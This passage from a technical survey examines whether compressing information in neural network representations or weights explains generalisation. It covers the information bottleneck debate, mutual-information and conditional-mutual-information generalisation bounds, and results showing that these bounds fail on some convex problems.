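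2. **Is the noise part of the network that people use?** If it is present only in the measurement, the result describes the geometry of the representations at a scale the experimenter chose. If it is present only in training, the result does not apply to the finished network.
3. **How wide are the bins, or how strong is the noise?** A trend that appears at only one setting is weak evidence. It also matters whether the width stays fixed or follows the range of the activations, since only a fixed width registers shrinking. Geiger concludes that results from different estimators are not directly comparable, even when the axes of the plots have the same labels.
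4. **How large is the sample?** With n equally likely inputs, I(X;Z) cannot exceed log₂ n. An estimate close to this ceiling shows only that the method could tell nearly all the inputs apart. For other estimators, the value should stay the same when the sample grows.
5. **Is there a control with known mutual information?** Shuffled pairs should give zero. McAllester and Stratos obtained 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs, which suggests an error of a few bits. A second control should have a large known value, such as the 26.6 bits shared by 128 pairs of Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.5. For large two-layer networks with random weights, Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, derived an exact formula and used it to test kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimators.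 Accuracy provides another check. A classifier that is 95% accurate on ten equally common digits must hold at least 2.9 bits about the label, but Geiger cites a study in which kernel density estimates for three such networks levelled off at about 1, 2 and 3 bits.

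## Does compressing a representation make a network generalise?

Researchers have worked hard to estimate I(X;Z) because of a theory that deep networks generalise well by discarding information about their inputs. In debating it, they have often mixed up three claims: that compression and performance are correlated, that one affects the other, and that a mathematical guarantee links them.

### The information bottleneck

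In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a rule for what a representation should keep. A good representation Z retains what the input X reveals about the label Y and discards the rest. Their information bottleneck objective is to find the representation that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where β is the number of bits about the input that one bit about the label is worth. Suppose X is the roll of a fair eight-sided die and Y records whether the roll was odd or even. With β = 2, a representation that copies the roll scores 3 − 2 = 1, and one that is always the same scores 0. One that records only odd or even scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is the lowest possible score.

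Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the idea to deep networks in 2015. They placed each layer on a chart called the information plane, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical. In the die example, the copy of the roll lies at (3, 1) and the odd-or-even record at (1, 1). Because of the data processing inequality, no layer can lie further right or higher than the one before it.

Compressing a representation may help a network generalise because it can base each estimate on more examples. Suppose a learner sees 80 rolls of an eight-sided die, with labels that are partly random. If the representation keeps the exact roll, the learner has to estimate the usual label for each face from about 10 examples. If it keeps only whether the roll is odd or even, the learner estimates the usual label for each of two groups from about 40 examples, so the estimates are more reliable.

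### A bound in which one bit is worth twice the data

Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that Tishby supervised, includes a bound that makes this argument precise. A representation that keeps I(X;Z) bits sorts the likely inputs into about 2^I(X;Z) groups. The number of examples needed grows with the number of groups, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

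gap² ≤ (2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / (2n)

With 50,000 examples, 95% confidence and an 11-bit representation, the bound limits the generalisation gap to about 14 percentage points. Either removing one bit or doubling the data lowers this limit to 10 points. The bound is vacuous unless I(X;Z) is below log₂ 2n, which is 16.6 bits here.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- **Typical inputs.** Each input has a very large number of parts, such as pixels, and each part depends directly on only a few others. Almost all inputs then have roughly the same probability, so the number of groups is close to 2^I(X;Z).
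- **Uncertain labels.** No input determines its label with complete certainty.
- **A fixed encoder.** The encoder, meaning the layers that turn X into Z, does not depend on the training set. The theorem does not state this condition, but its proof needs it.

In deep learning, the encoder depends on the training set. Shwartz-Ziv acknowledges that this dependence could cause considerable overfitting, but argues that stochastic gradient descent avoids it.

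### Two phases of training, and the replies

The main evidence for the theory was Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 experiment. Their tanh network had 12 binary inputs, hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, and two outputs. In the information plane, the layers first moved up as they gained information about the label, then moved slowly left as the binned estimate of I(X;Z) fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that this second phase, compression, is why deep networks generalise well.

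They attributed the compression to stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, different batches produce similar changes to the weights. Once the training error is low, the differences between batches dominate, and the weights move randomly. According to the theory, this movement is mostly in directions that do not affect the loss. This adds noise to irrelevant features and so removes information about them.

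In later work on handwritten digits, again with tanh units, Shwartz-Ziv and his co-authors found that the wandering and the compression began at almost the same point in training. For a larger image classifier with ReLU units, they estimated only an upper bound on the information, which can fall while the information itself stays the same.

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the 2017 result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. To estimate I(X;Z), they divided the range between the lowest and highest activations into 100 bins. The estimate rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Using a kernel density estimator and a larger network trained on handwritten digits, they again found compression in the tanh layers but not in the ReLU layers.

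Three further experiments addressed the proposed causes and effects:

- They trained networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches. Compression was about the same as before, so this randomness was not its main cause. The change in the gradients also occurred in networks that did not compress.
- They studied deep linear networks, for which they could calculate the information exactly once they had assumed some noise. These networks did not compress during training, and whether a network generalised did not depend on compression.
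- They gave networks some inputs that mattered for the task and others that did not. Information about the irrelevant inputs fell, but it fell while the network was fitting the data, not in a later phase. The total information about the input could still rise.

The last experiment is consistent with part of the original intuition. A network that generalises has to ignore irrelevant inputs, but I(X;Z) may not reveal this because it also includes information about the relevant inputs.

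Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, describe the debate that followed on OpenReview, a public site for reviewing papers. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics, Saxe and colleagues, did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that showed both the fitting and compression phases. The critics repeated their tests with two other estimators and again found no compression in ReLU layers. Noshad and colleagues then applied a new estimator to the disputed ReLU network and found both phases.

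Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the need for an estimator by training networks whose activations were rounded to 8 bits, so that each unit had at most 256 possible values. Because later layers received the rounded values, the rounding was part of the network and the information could be computed exactly. On the 2017 task, the output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. Networks with many units per layer lost no information, even at 8 bits.

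Compression can therefore be real in a network with limited precision, but it depends on the activation function and width. These experiments show when it happens but do not establish whether it improves generalisation.

When I(X;Z) fell in the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, it fell because training had clustered the representations of similar inputs. But their digit classifier did just as well without noise, when I(X;Z) cannot meaningfully fall.

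Gabrié and colleagues used their exact formula to track information in wide networks as they trained on synthetic data. They saw compression in only some cases, and did not find that it caused generalisation. Shwartz-Ziv and Alexander Alemi later studied infinitely wide networks, for which many information measures also have exact formulas, and observed no compression phase. Geiger lists their paper among those that reject a causal link between compression and generalisation, but Shwartz-Ziv writes in his thesis that compression of the input did contribute to generalisation in these networks.

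**Networks that cannot compress.** In a reversible network (RevNet), the input to each block of layers can be recomputed from the block's output, so the blocks lose no information. Adilova and colleagues point out that RevNets have matched the best accuracy of their time. Compression in the hidden layers is therefore not necessary for good generalisation, though it may still help in other networks.

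In a 2020 review, Geiger tabulated 20 sets of experiments. Researchers found compression in six, found none in five, and had mixed results in nine. In six of the 20, including those of Saxe, Goldfeld, Gabrié and their colleagues, they rejected a causal link between compression and generalisation. Geiger judged the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one, and concluded that a representation must keep the relevant information but does not seem to need to discard the rest.

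Some networks trained with a penalty on I(X;Z) in the loss have performed better than ordinary ones. However, the penalty is normally an approximation that also adds noise and favours simple arrangements of the representations. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) cites an argument by Amjad and Geiger that these side effects account for the improvement. If so, the experiments show that the training method helps, but not that lower mutual information is the reason.

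### An encoder that memorises and still looks compressed

The theory has a more basic problem than the mixed experimental results. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe an encoder for a task with two equally common classes. It looks up each training input's label and outputs that label as the representation. On the training set, I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) are both 1 bit, so the encoder is an ideal solution to the information bottleneck problem. But it has learnt nothing about other inputs, and may be wrong on half of them.

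I(X;Z) measures how many groups the encoder sorts inputs into, but not how freely it could choose those groups. There are 2^50,000 ways to sort 50,000 inputs into two groups. An encoder that chooses among all of them after seeing the labels can fit any binary labels, including random ones.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels shows that this happens in practice. Let Z be the class that a ten-class classifier predicts. Z has ten possible values, so I(X;Z) is at most 3.32 bits for any such classifier. With 50,000 training images, the bound in the thesis would then limit the generalisation gap to 1.2 percentage points, but the gap for the Inception network with random labels was 90 points. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks with stochastic gradient descent, so this method does not reliably prevent this kind of overfitting, although Shwartz-Ziv had suggested that it does.

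#### Fixed encoders

If the encoder does not depend on the training set, low entropy does help, though less than the original bound implies. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved that for two classes and features with entropy H, the gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

(2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

This number is enormous for small gaps because the exponent is divided by ε. They also proved that some distributions need about 2^((H−1)/ε) examples. For an entropy H of 2 bits and a target gap ε of 1 percentage point, that is 2^100 examples.

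Such distributions have a few common values and a vast number of rare ones. Suppose that 99% of inputs are blank and the other 1% are spread evenly over 2^92 rare patterns. The entropy is only 1 bit. If coin flips determine the label of each rare pattern, a learner that has seen a million examples will have seen almost none of the rare patterns. It can label every training example correctly but will be wrong on half of the new rare patterns, so the gap is 0.5 percentage points. The original bound would put it at no more than about 0.2 points.

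The original bound excludes such cases by assuming that nearly all inputs are typical. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues reply that this holds only as the entropy tends to infinity, whereas the bound is useful for almost any real dataset only if the entropy is at most about 30 bits. Even an input with a billion independent parts need not be typical. With 2^30 parts, each "on" with probability 2^−30, the entropy is about 31 bits. A typical input would have exactly one part on, but 37% of inputs have none and 26% have two or more.

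Some older bounds do cover encoders that depend on the training data. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues examined two, from 2010 and 2018, and found that both contain a constant larger than the reciprocal of the rarest input's probability. For the 4,096 equally likely inputs of the 2017 experiment, the bounds would require more than a billion examples to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in the quantities they cover, even if the representation held only 1 bit. With that many examples, the learner would have seen every possible input many times.

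### Adding what the encoder holds about the training set

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the theory by adding a second term. They began with a fixed encoder and proved that the gap is at most of the order of

√((I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n)

I(X;Z|Y) is the information that the representation Z carries about the input X beyond what the label Y gives, and it equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y). If a network represents all cats with one pattern and all dogs with another, I(X;Z|Y) is zero, although I(X;Z) is 1 bit. I(X;Z) can reach zero only if the representation loses all information about the label.

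In this formula the information is no longer an exponent, so reducing I(X;Z|Y) from 11 bits to 10 cuts the number of examples needed by only about 8%, rather than by half. The result applies directly when a developer trains an encoder on one dataset, freezes it, and then trains only the last layers on another.

For an encoder that learns from the training set S, the order of the bound becomes

√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n)

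where φ is the encoder. I(φ;S) is the information that the encoder holds about the training set, a form of weight compression when it is low. The bound holds for every layer, so the layer with the smallest sum gives the best guarantee. Later layers usually hold less about the input, but the encoder that produces them includes more weights and so can hold more about the training set.

The new term accounts for encoders that memorise the training set. An encoder that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes holds at least 166,000 bits of information about the training set. Even with I(X;Z|Y) = 0, the formula gives √(166,000/50,000) = 1.8, or 180%. A bound above 100% is vacuous, which is appropriate for a network that has learnt nothing general.

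The theorem guarantees that the gap is small if both terms are small enough compared with the number of examples. The gap may still be small if either term is large, as in reversible networks. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling this information as one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one. Their experiments provide separate evidence, since the sum of the two terms correlated with the gap better than either term did alone.

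The formula also leaves out factors that grow at most logarithmically with n but can depend on the network and the data, and these can be large. Suppose there are 2^100 equally likely images with labels assigned by coin flip, Z is the image, and the later layers memorise 50,000 examples. The encoder is fixed, so I(φ;S) is zero, and I(X;Z|Y) is about 99 bits. Without the extra factors the formula gives a gap of 4.5 percentage points, but the actual gap is 50, so the factors must raise the result at least 11-fold. The theorem shows how the gap shrinks as the dataset grows, but the short formula should not be used to calculate the gap as a percentage.

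The main theorem assumes a finite number of possible inputs and encoders, as on any digital computer. For continuous inputs, where I(X;Z|Y) can be infinite, Kawaguchi and colleagues allow binning if the bound adds twice the largest change in loss the binning could cause. Wider bins lower the information but increase this term, so an experimenter cannot improve the guarantee just by choosing convenient bins.

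### When information and clustering disagree

Many of the experiments above that reported compression may have detected clustering instead, so it matters whether the two occur together. Adilova and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on about 500 trained networks.

Their measure of clustering comes from research on neural collapse. In many well-trained classifiers, the last hidden layer maps all the training examples of a class to almost the same point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. Neural collapse is enough to make the classes easy to separate, but it is not necessary for good generalisation, and reversible networks show little of it. For c classes with centres μᵢ and variances Varᵢ, the measure is

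NC = 1/(c(c−1)) Σ (Varᵢ + Varⱼ) / ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of classes

A low NC means tight, well-separated clusters, which is strong geometric compression.

#### A toy case

Adilova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-dimensional representation. The encoder places the inputs of each class around a centre, with variance s² in each direction, and then adds Gaussian noise with variance σ². The information beyond the label is

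I(X;Z|Y) = log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

For two classes whose centres are 2 apart, each with an average variance of 2(s² + σ²), NC is (s² + σ²)/2.

| Case | Spread s² | Noise σ² | I(X;Z\|Y) | NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 6.7 bits | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 1.0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 6.7 bits | 0.005 |

Going from A to B adds noise, which removes information but makes the clusters looser. C instead moves the inputs of each class closer together, which removes the same amount of information but makes the clusters much tighter. The clusters in D are tighter still, yet D holds as much information as A because its noise is so weak that it hides few differences between inputs.

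Whether information and clustering rise and fall together therefore depends on whether training moves the points or changes the noise. Goldfeld and colleagues fixed the noise in their networks, and training moved the points, as from A to C. A network that learns how much noise to add can also compress by adding more, as from A to B.

#### Why dropout keeps the information finite

Half of the study used networks with Gaussian dropout, in which Z is the activation f(x) multiplied by a random number D. Proving that I(X;Z) is finite is difficult because the noise shrinks with the activation. Near f(x) = 0 there is almost no noise, so the output could in principle carry unlimited information about the input.

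Adilova and colleagues proved that it does not. For a single unit, the argument is as follows:

1. The mutual information is h(Z) − h(Z|X), where h is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous quantities. It can be negative, and it becomes minus infinity for a quantity without any noise.
2. The variance of Z is finite, which sets an upper limit on h(Z).
3. For a given input, Z is the noise D scaled by f(x), so its differential entropy is h(D) + log|f(x)|. The mutual information can be infinite only if the average of log|f(X)| is minus infinity.
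4. Smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. A network built from them can approach zero only as fast as some power of the distance to the nearest point where it equals zero. The logarithm of a power falls slowly enough for its average to stay finite.

For example, if X is uniform between 0 and 1 and f(x) = x³, the average of log₂|f(X)| is −4.3 bits. The function e^(−1/x²), which is not analytic at zero, shrinks so fast there that the average is minus infinity. The theorem also requires that the inputs lie in a bounded region and have a bounded probability density. An earlier proof covered ReLU networks.

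#### Results on about 500 networks

The study used eight set-ups and five datasets, four of images and one of news articles. In each set-up, the researchers varied one setting and trained five networks for each value, each with a different random seed.

| Noise | Networks and data | Setting varied |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt by the network (conditional entropy bottleneck) | Fully connected network and LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST; WideResNet on CIFAR-10; DenseNet on CIFAR-100 | Weight β of the classification loss relative to I(X;Z\|Y) |
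| Gaussian dropout | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10; VGG11 on SVHN; DenseNet on CIFAR-100; MiniBERT on AG News | Strength of a term that rewards or penalises clustering |

They compared the finished networks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The results on the training data were:

| Quantities compared | Learnt noise | Dropout |
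|---|---|---|
| Mutual information and NC | −0.75 | −0.46 |
| Accuracy and mutual information | 0.59 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy and NC | −0.89 | −0.05 |

The first row shows that networks that held more information about the input tended to have tighter clusters, the opposite of what earlier work suggested. In the networks with learnt noise, those that compressed more were also less accurate, because a low β makes the network add noise even when this worsens classification. In the dropout networks, neither measure predicted accuracy well, and their correlations with the generalisation gap were about 0.1 or less.

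The two halves of the study used different estimators and measured slightly different quantities, I(X;Z|Y) for learnt noise and I(X;Z) for dropout. This probably matters little, because the two quantities can differ by only a few bits, and I(X;Z) was far larger than that in the dropout networks.

The correlation between information and clustering could also change sign. Adilova and colleagues compared three groups of dropout networks and found a correlation of −0.54 for networks that underfitted CIFAR-100, 0.27 for VGG11 networks that trained normally, and 0.37 for VGG11 networks that overfitted. They suggest that generalisation may be a confounder, which affects both information and clustering and so produces a correlation between them.

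That remains a hypothesis. The three groups differ in more than how well they generalise. The first has a different architecture and dataset from the other two, and the correlations in the two VGG11 groups are similar. In the networks with learnt noise, information, clustering and accuracy also have a known common cause, because the researchers changed β and this affected all three. Testing the hypothesis would require experiments that change one of these while holding the others fixed, which Adilova and colleagues leave to future work. They advise against using mutual information and clustering as substitutes for each other, or basing claims about generalisation on either one alone.

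## Bounding error by the information weights keep about the training set

Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound needed a term for the information that the encoder holds about the training set. An older bound applies the same idea to the whole network and ignores the representations. It limits the generalisation gap using I(W;S), the information that the trained weights W hold about the training set S. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

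expected gap ≤ √(2σ² I(W;S) / n)

where n is the number of training examples and σ limits how widely the loss varies between examples. The information is in nats, not bits. "Expected" means an average over training sets and training runs.

### Deriving the bound

Let g(S,W) be the generalisation gap for weights W and training set S. If the weights do not depend on S, the average of g is zero. Training makes them depend on S, and the proof limits how far this dependence can move the average:

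1. **Change of measure.** Let P be the distribution of training sets paired with the weights they produced, and Q the distribution of training sets paired with weights from an unrelated training run. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which the MINE estimator also uses, states that D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[F] − ln E_Q[e^F] for any function F. The divergence D(P‖Q) is I(W;S). With F = λg for a positive number λ, the first average is λ times the expected gap.
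2. **Sub-Gaussian assumption.** For any fixed weights, the loss on a random example must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. An average over n independent examples then has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ/√n, so ln E_Q[e^(λg)] ≤ λ²σ²/(2n).
3. **Choice of λ.** Together, these steps give I(W;S) ≥ λ × gap − λ²σ²/(2n). The right-hand side is largest when λ = n × gap/σ², where it equals n × gap²/(2σ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

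Any loss between 0 and 1 satisfies the assumption with σ = 1/2, so the bound becomes √(I(W;S)/(2n)). With 50,000 examples, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 if the weights keep no more than 250 nats of information about the training set. This is about 360 bits, or one bit for every 139 examples. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, 100 parameters could hold that much information.

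For a network that has memorised the 166,000 bits in 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels, the bound is at least 107%, which is vacuous.

A limit on the average gap only weakly limits the gap in a single training run. Xu and Raginsky also give a formula for how many training examples are enough to keep the gap small with high probability. If I(W;S) is 250 nats, the formula gives 4 million examples to keep the gap within 5 percentage points in 95% of runs, compared with 50,000 to keep the average gap within 5 points.

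The bound also does not limit the training loss. A method that ignores its data has I(W;S) = 0 and no generalisation gap, but it learns nothing. The Gibbs algorithm explicitly balances fitting the data against keeping information about it. It picks weights w with probability proportional to Q(w)e^(−βL(w)), where L(w) is the training loss, Q is a preference fixed in advance, and a larger β means a closer fit to the data. For 1,000 candidate functions with no preference among them, 50,000 examples and β = 831, Xu and Raginsky's result puts the expected loss within 1.7 percentage points of the best candidate's. Half of that margin allows for imperfect fit and half for the generalisation gap.

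### Why the information can be infinite

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that when training is deterministic and the weights and examples are both continuous, I(W;S) is infinite and the bound is vacuous. This happens because the training set determines the weights exactly and a real number has unlimited digits. I(X;Z) is infinite in a deterministic network for the same reason.

The mutual information between the weights and the training set, I(W;S), can be infinite even for very simple methods. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, give the example of averaging numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. More generally, a method that reveals a single continuous example can have infinite I(W;S), although revealing one example among thousands hardly affects generalisation.

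On a digital computer, I(W;S) is finite but can still be very large. If every training set led to different weights, I(W;S) would equal the entropy of the training set. A single CIFAR-10 photograph takes up 24,576 bits before compression, while the limit on I(W;S) for all 50,000 training photographs is 360 bits.

### One example at a time, and noisy training

The training loss is an average over single examples, so the gap depends only on how the weights relate to each example separately. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, used this to replace I(W;S) with the information I(W;Zᵢ) that the weights hold about each example Zᵢ. For a loss between 0 and 1,

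expected gap ≤ (1/n) Σ √(I(W;Zᵢ)/2)

This bound is never worse than the original, and it can be finite when I(W;S) is infinite. For example, training could consist of averaging n draws from a Gaussian with variance 1, with squared error as the loss. The average of 100 draws contains only 0.007 bits of information about any one of them. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for the bound and the true gap in this problem. By these formulas, the bound is 0.143 and the gap 0.02 for 100 draws, and the bound is 0.0141 and the gap 0.0002 for 10,000 draws. The bound is looser relative to the gap with more draws because it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, while the gap shrinks as 1/n.

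Another fix is to add noise during training. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights at every step, so the weights can gain only a finite amount of information about the data each time. Bu and colleagues obtained a tighter bound for SGLD than earlier work had.

If a gradient step has length at most s and we add noise with standard deviation τ to each weight, the step reveals at most s²/(2τ²) nats about the training set. With τ = s, this is half a nat, so a limit of 250 nats allows 500 steps. But in a network with a million weights, noise of this size moves the weights about 1,000 times as far as the gradient does. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) makes the general point that the noise has to grow with the number of weights to give a useful bound, and that this much noise leads to a high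 training loss.

### Hiding which examples were used

Steinke and Zakynthinou asked a narrower question: do the weights reveal which examples the training used? Their analysis imagines a pool of 2n examples in n pairs. A fair coin flip selects one example from each pair for training, and the other, called the ghost, plays no part. Let U be the list of coin flips. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the weights give about U to someone who can see the whole pool:

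CMI = I(W;U | pool)

There are only n coin flips, so the CMI is at most n bits, even for deterministic training on continuous data. A network that stores exact copies of k training examples, and nothing about the rest, has a CMI of k bits, however large each example is. For a loss between 0 and 1,

expected gap ≤ √(2 CMI / n)

with the CMI in nats. At the maximum of n bits, the bound is 118%. A gap of 0.05 with 50,000 examples allows 62.5 nats, or 90 bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou have a better result for networks that fit their training data perfectly, in which the expected loss on new data is at most 3 CMI/n. A loss of 0.05 then allows 1,202 bits.

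Several older guarantees work by limiting the conditional mutual information (CMI). A support vector machine, for example, depends on only a few of its training examples, the support vectors. If n training examples always yield k support vectors, the CMI is at most k ln(2n) nats. With 50 support vectors, 50,000 training examples and no training errors, the expected error is at most 3.5%.

Calculating the CMI exactly means considering all 2^n possible lists of coin flips. A leave-one-out version uses a pool of n + 1 examples and hides which one training omitted, so there are only n + 1 cases. According to *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026), this version takes less computation but gives a looser bound.

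### Measuring predictions and losses instead of weights

Estimating the information in millions of weights is impractical even with a small pool, because each sample of the weights requires a complete training run. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) replaces the weights with the network's predictions on the pool. A two-class classifier can make only four combinations of predictions on a pair, and the coin flip has two results, so the experimenter can estimate the information from a table of eight probabilities, which takes a moderate number of training runs.

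A bound based on predictions also excludes irrelevant information. A network might store facts about its training set in weights it never uses, which would raise a bound based on weights without affecting generalisation.

Later work replaced predictions with the losses on each pair, and then with the difference between the two losses. Each quantity is a function of the one before, so by the data processing inequality the information cannot increase. Wang and Mao proved in 2023 that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most (1/n) Σ √(2 I(Xᵢ;Uᵢ)), where Xᵢ is the loss difference for pair i.

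| Information measured | Limit on the expected gap | Budget for a gap of 0.05 with n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the whole training set | √(I/(2n)) | 361 bits |
| Weights and one example | Average of √(I/2) | 0.0072 bits per example |
| Weights and coin flips | √(2I/n) | 90 bits |
| Weights and coin flips, with no training loss | 3I/n | 1,202 bits |
| Weights and the omitted example | About √(I/2) | 0.0072 bits |
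| Loss difference and coin flip, for one pair | Average of √(2I) | 0.0018 bits per pair |

Each row measures a different quantity, so the budgets do not form a ranking. Copying one photograph into the weights could exceed the first budget many times over, but it would use only one bit of the third.

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on its training set and is wrong on 10% of new examples. In 90% of pairs, both losses are zero, so they don't show which example was used for training. In the other 10%, the misclassified example must be the ghost, the one not used for training. The loss differences therefore provide 0.1 bits of information per pair, and Wang and Mao's bound is 37%, compared with the true gap of 10%.

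The information in this example, 0.1 bits, happens to equal the gap, but Lu and colleagues describe a bound for losses of 0 or 1 that is exact in general. However, to obtain the 0.1 bits, the experimenter must measure how often the classifier is wrong on ghosts, which is its test error. Nadjahi and colleagues object that the whole approach needs a second dataset, which the experimenter could use to estimate the test error directly. A bound based on losses is therefore more useful for analysing why a method generalises than for certifying a particular network.

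A bound based on predictions can also be far too high. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) reports a case early in training where the bound is large but the generalisation gap is small. It connects this with membership inference, which can succeed even against models that generalise well.

### Numbers for neural networks

Nadjahi and colleagues returned to I(W;S), which needs no spare data, and made the weights carry less. Before training, they chose a random subspace with d dimensions, where d is much smaller than the number of weights D. Training could then move the weights only within that subspace, so d numbers described the result. They called this slicing. They also rounded the d numbers to a few levels, so that the length of a code for them limits I(W;S) and no estimator is necessary. With L levels and an entropy of H bits per number, the limit is about

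dH + L(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits

For example, 1,000 numbers with eight levels and an entropy of 2 bits each take up at most 2,210 bits. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the gap is then at most 11 percentage points. Rounding without slicing would not be enough, because a network with 199,210 one-bit weights could hold 199,210 bits, which gives a bound of 107 percentage points.

Nadjahi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for fully connected networks with 199,210 weights on MNIST and 656,810 weights on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that other methods, including some PAC-Bayes bounds, give tighter guarantees. A smaller d lowers both the gap and the bound, but it also restricts what the network can learn, and it raised the test error in their experiments with a simple linear classifier.

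They also proved a version of the bound for weights that lie near the subspace rather than exactly in it, with an extra term for the distance. They tested this version on a network of 1,794,000 weights trained on 1,000 digits, adding a penalty during training to keep the weights close to the subspace.

### Easy problems that force high information

These repairs make the information finite and sometimes measurable. Other results show that on some easy problems, every successful method must retain a lot of information about the training set, so the bounds fail to explain generalisation that does occur.

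A threshold function outputs 1 if a number exceeds some value and 0 otherwise. The class has a VC dimension of 1 and is easy to learn. Steinke and Zakynthinou report a result by Bassily and colleagues for methods that always return a threshold that fits the training data. For some distribution, I(W;S) must be at least proportional to (log log N)/n², where N is the number of possible inputs. This lower bound grows without limit as N increases, but extremely slowly. For 64-bit inputs, log₂ log₂ N is only 6, so on a computer this result alone forces I(W;S) up very little. CMI avoids the problem entirely, because a suitable learning method can keep it low whenever the VC dimension is low.

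In a convex problem, the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Livni studied one of the simplest convex problems, in which each example z has d coordinates, each either 1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss is the squared distance between the weights w and z. The best weights are the mean of the distribution, and the number of examples needed to get close to the lowest loss does not depend on d.

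Livni proved that I(W;S) must still grow with d. For any method that learns at the best general rate from n examples, there is a distribution for which I(W;S) is at least about d/n^3.5. If n is fixed and d increases, the Xu–Raginsky bound therefore grows without limit, while the true gap stays below a constant divided by √n. Adding noise does not help, because the theorem covers every method that learns. The bound for single examples fails in the same way.

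This result leaves open whether the weights memorise many examples or just one in great detail. Conditional mutual information (CMI) distinguishes the two because each example can add at most one bit to it. Haghifam and colleagues showed in 2023 that CMI bounds also fail for gradient descent on some convex problems. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) extended this finding to every successful method.

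*An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) analyses a version of Livni's problem that shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with 64,000 coordinates each, every coordinate is positive or negative with equal probability, and the trained weights are the average of the examples. Multiplying the weights by an example, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results gives about 0.001 for a training example, since it makes up a thousandth of the average, and about 0 for a new example. The random variation is 0.000125 in both cases, so the totals identify nearly every training example.

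The CMI is therefore close to its maximum of 1,000 bits, and the CMI bound for this type of problem is about 2.4. With half the squared distance as the loss, the actual gap is only 0.001. The gap is small because being in the training set hardly changes an example's loss, even though each coin flip is easy to read from the weights.

Attias and colleagues proved that no other method avoids this on every distribution. On a similar convex problem, any method whose loss is within ε of the best has a CMI of at least a constant times 1/ε² for some distribution. About 1/ε² examples are enough to reach that loss, so the output of a method that uses no more data than it needs reveals a constant fraction of the coin flips. The CMI bound then stays above a constant, however large n is.

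They also constructed an adversary that can recognise a constant fraction of the training examples while rarely mistaking new ones for training examples. In this sense, successful learning on these problems requires memorisation. If the loss also curves upwards at a minimum rate, both the CMI and the number of examples are proportional to 1/ε instead, and the bound fails again. Bounds on CMI for single examples are no better. The proofs need the number of weights to grow at least as fast as n² log n, where n is the number of training examples.

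### What newer bounds tighten

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) sharpens the change-of-measure step for several kinds of divergence. For KL divergence, its inequality matches the best one already known. Mutual information is a KL divergence, so the new inequality does not tighten the bounds above.

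Lu and colleagues unified the different pools by having training use n examples from a pool of n + m. With m = 1 this gives the leave-one-out bound, and as m tends to infinity it approaches the original kind of bound, which has no pool. They also tightened some bounds by assuming that the observer sees only one example from the pool, and showed the improvement on simple problems. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) lists other variants, which use different divergences or take the stability of the training method into account. None of this changes how much the weights reveal in the convex problems, so a bound that avoids the limit has to measure something else.

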